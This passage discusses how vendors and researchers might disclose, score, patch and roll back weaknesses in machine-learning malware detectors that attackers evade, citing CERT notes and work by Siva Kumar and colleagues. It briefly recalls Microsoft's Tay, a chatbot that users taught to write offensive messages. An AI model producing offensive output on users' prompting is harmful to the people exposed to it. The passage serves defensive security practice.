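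The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a note in 2019 about one company's products, those of Cylance. In 2020 it published another note warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, are open to attacks that cause misclassification. That warning applies to so many products that a customer can do almost nothing with it. A useful warning would have a level of detail between the two, such as describing a particular change that works against a particular series of models.

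Severity is also hard to score. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that it was unclear how to rate weaknesses in machine learning with the usual scoring system, which measures a flaw's effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The damage from an evasion comes from the malware that gets through, not from any harm to the detector, and that malware may be a nuisance program or ransomware that closes a hospital. The success rate matters as well, because an evasion may work on 15% of malicious files or on 90%, whereas an exploit for a software bug normally works on every unpatched copy.

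Patching raises a similar difficulty. Correcting a missing length check protects customers who install the update from that bug, but retraining a model may only cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 12%, and there is no agreed point at which the weakness counts as fixed. Because attacks often transfer between models, Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked how to confirm that a repaired model performs as well as the old one but doesn't share its weaknesses. The file-by-file comparison and the store of old evasive files now provide a partial check, but they cover only known malware and known attacks.

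Turning the model off is seldom a good option. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that Microsoft suspended Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to write offensive messages, but that suspending a model may be impossible when it runs on customers' devices. Suspending an antivirus model is also more harmful than suspending a chatbot, because it leaves customers exposed to all the malware that only the model caught.

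Returning to an earlier model is faster than retraining, but attackers may already know how to get past it. The switch can also fail, for example if the old model can't read the current feature extractor's output. The vendor should therefore archive each model with its extractor, threshold and override lists, and rehearse the switch in advance. Booth and colleagues add that a plan for repairing a model should allow for the time and expense of rebuilding it. In the meantime, signatures can block the known evasive files.

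Publishing the details of a weakness is also riskier when the repair is partial. Researchers often withhold the details of an ordinary bug until customers have had time to install the patch, after which the details are of little use against those customers. A description of an evasion method may still help attackers against the repaired model, and against other vendors' models that learned the same pattern from the same public files. A researcher who finds such a method should ideally test it on several products and tell all the affected vendors before publishing.

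The vendor's disclosure policy can make such reports easier to use by asking for a working sample, the product and model versions, the settings, and whether the rest of the product was switched on. The vendor's own notice should describe the kind of change involved, give the attack success rate on the same files before and after the repair, and say whether customers need to do anything. It should identify models by a number or hash that customers can look up in the product, since the program's version number may not have changed in months.
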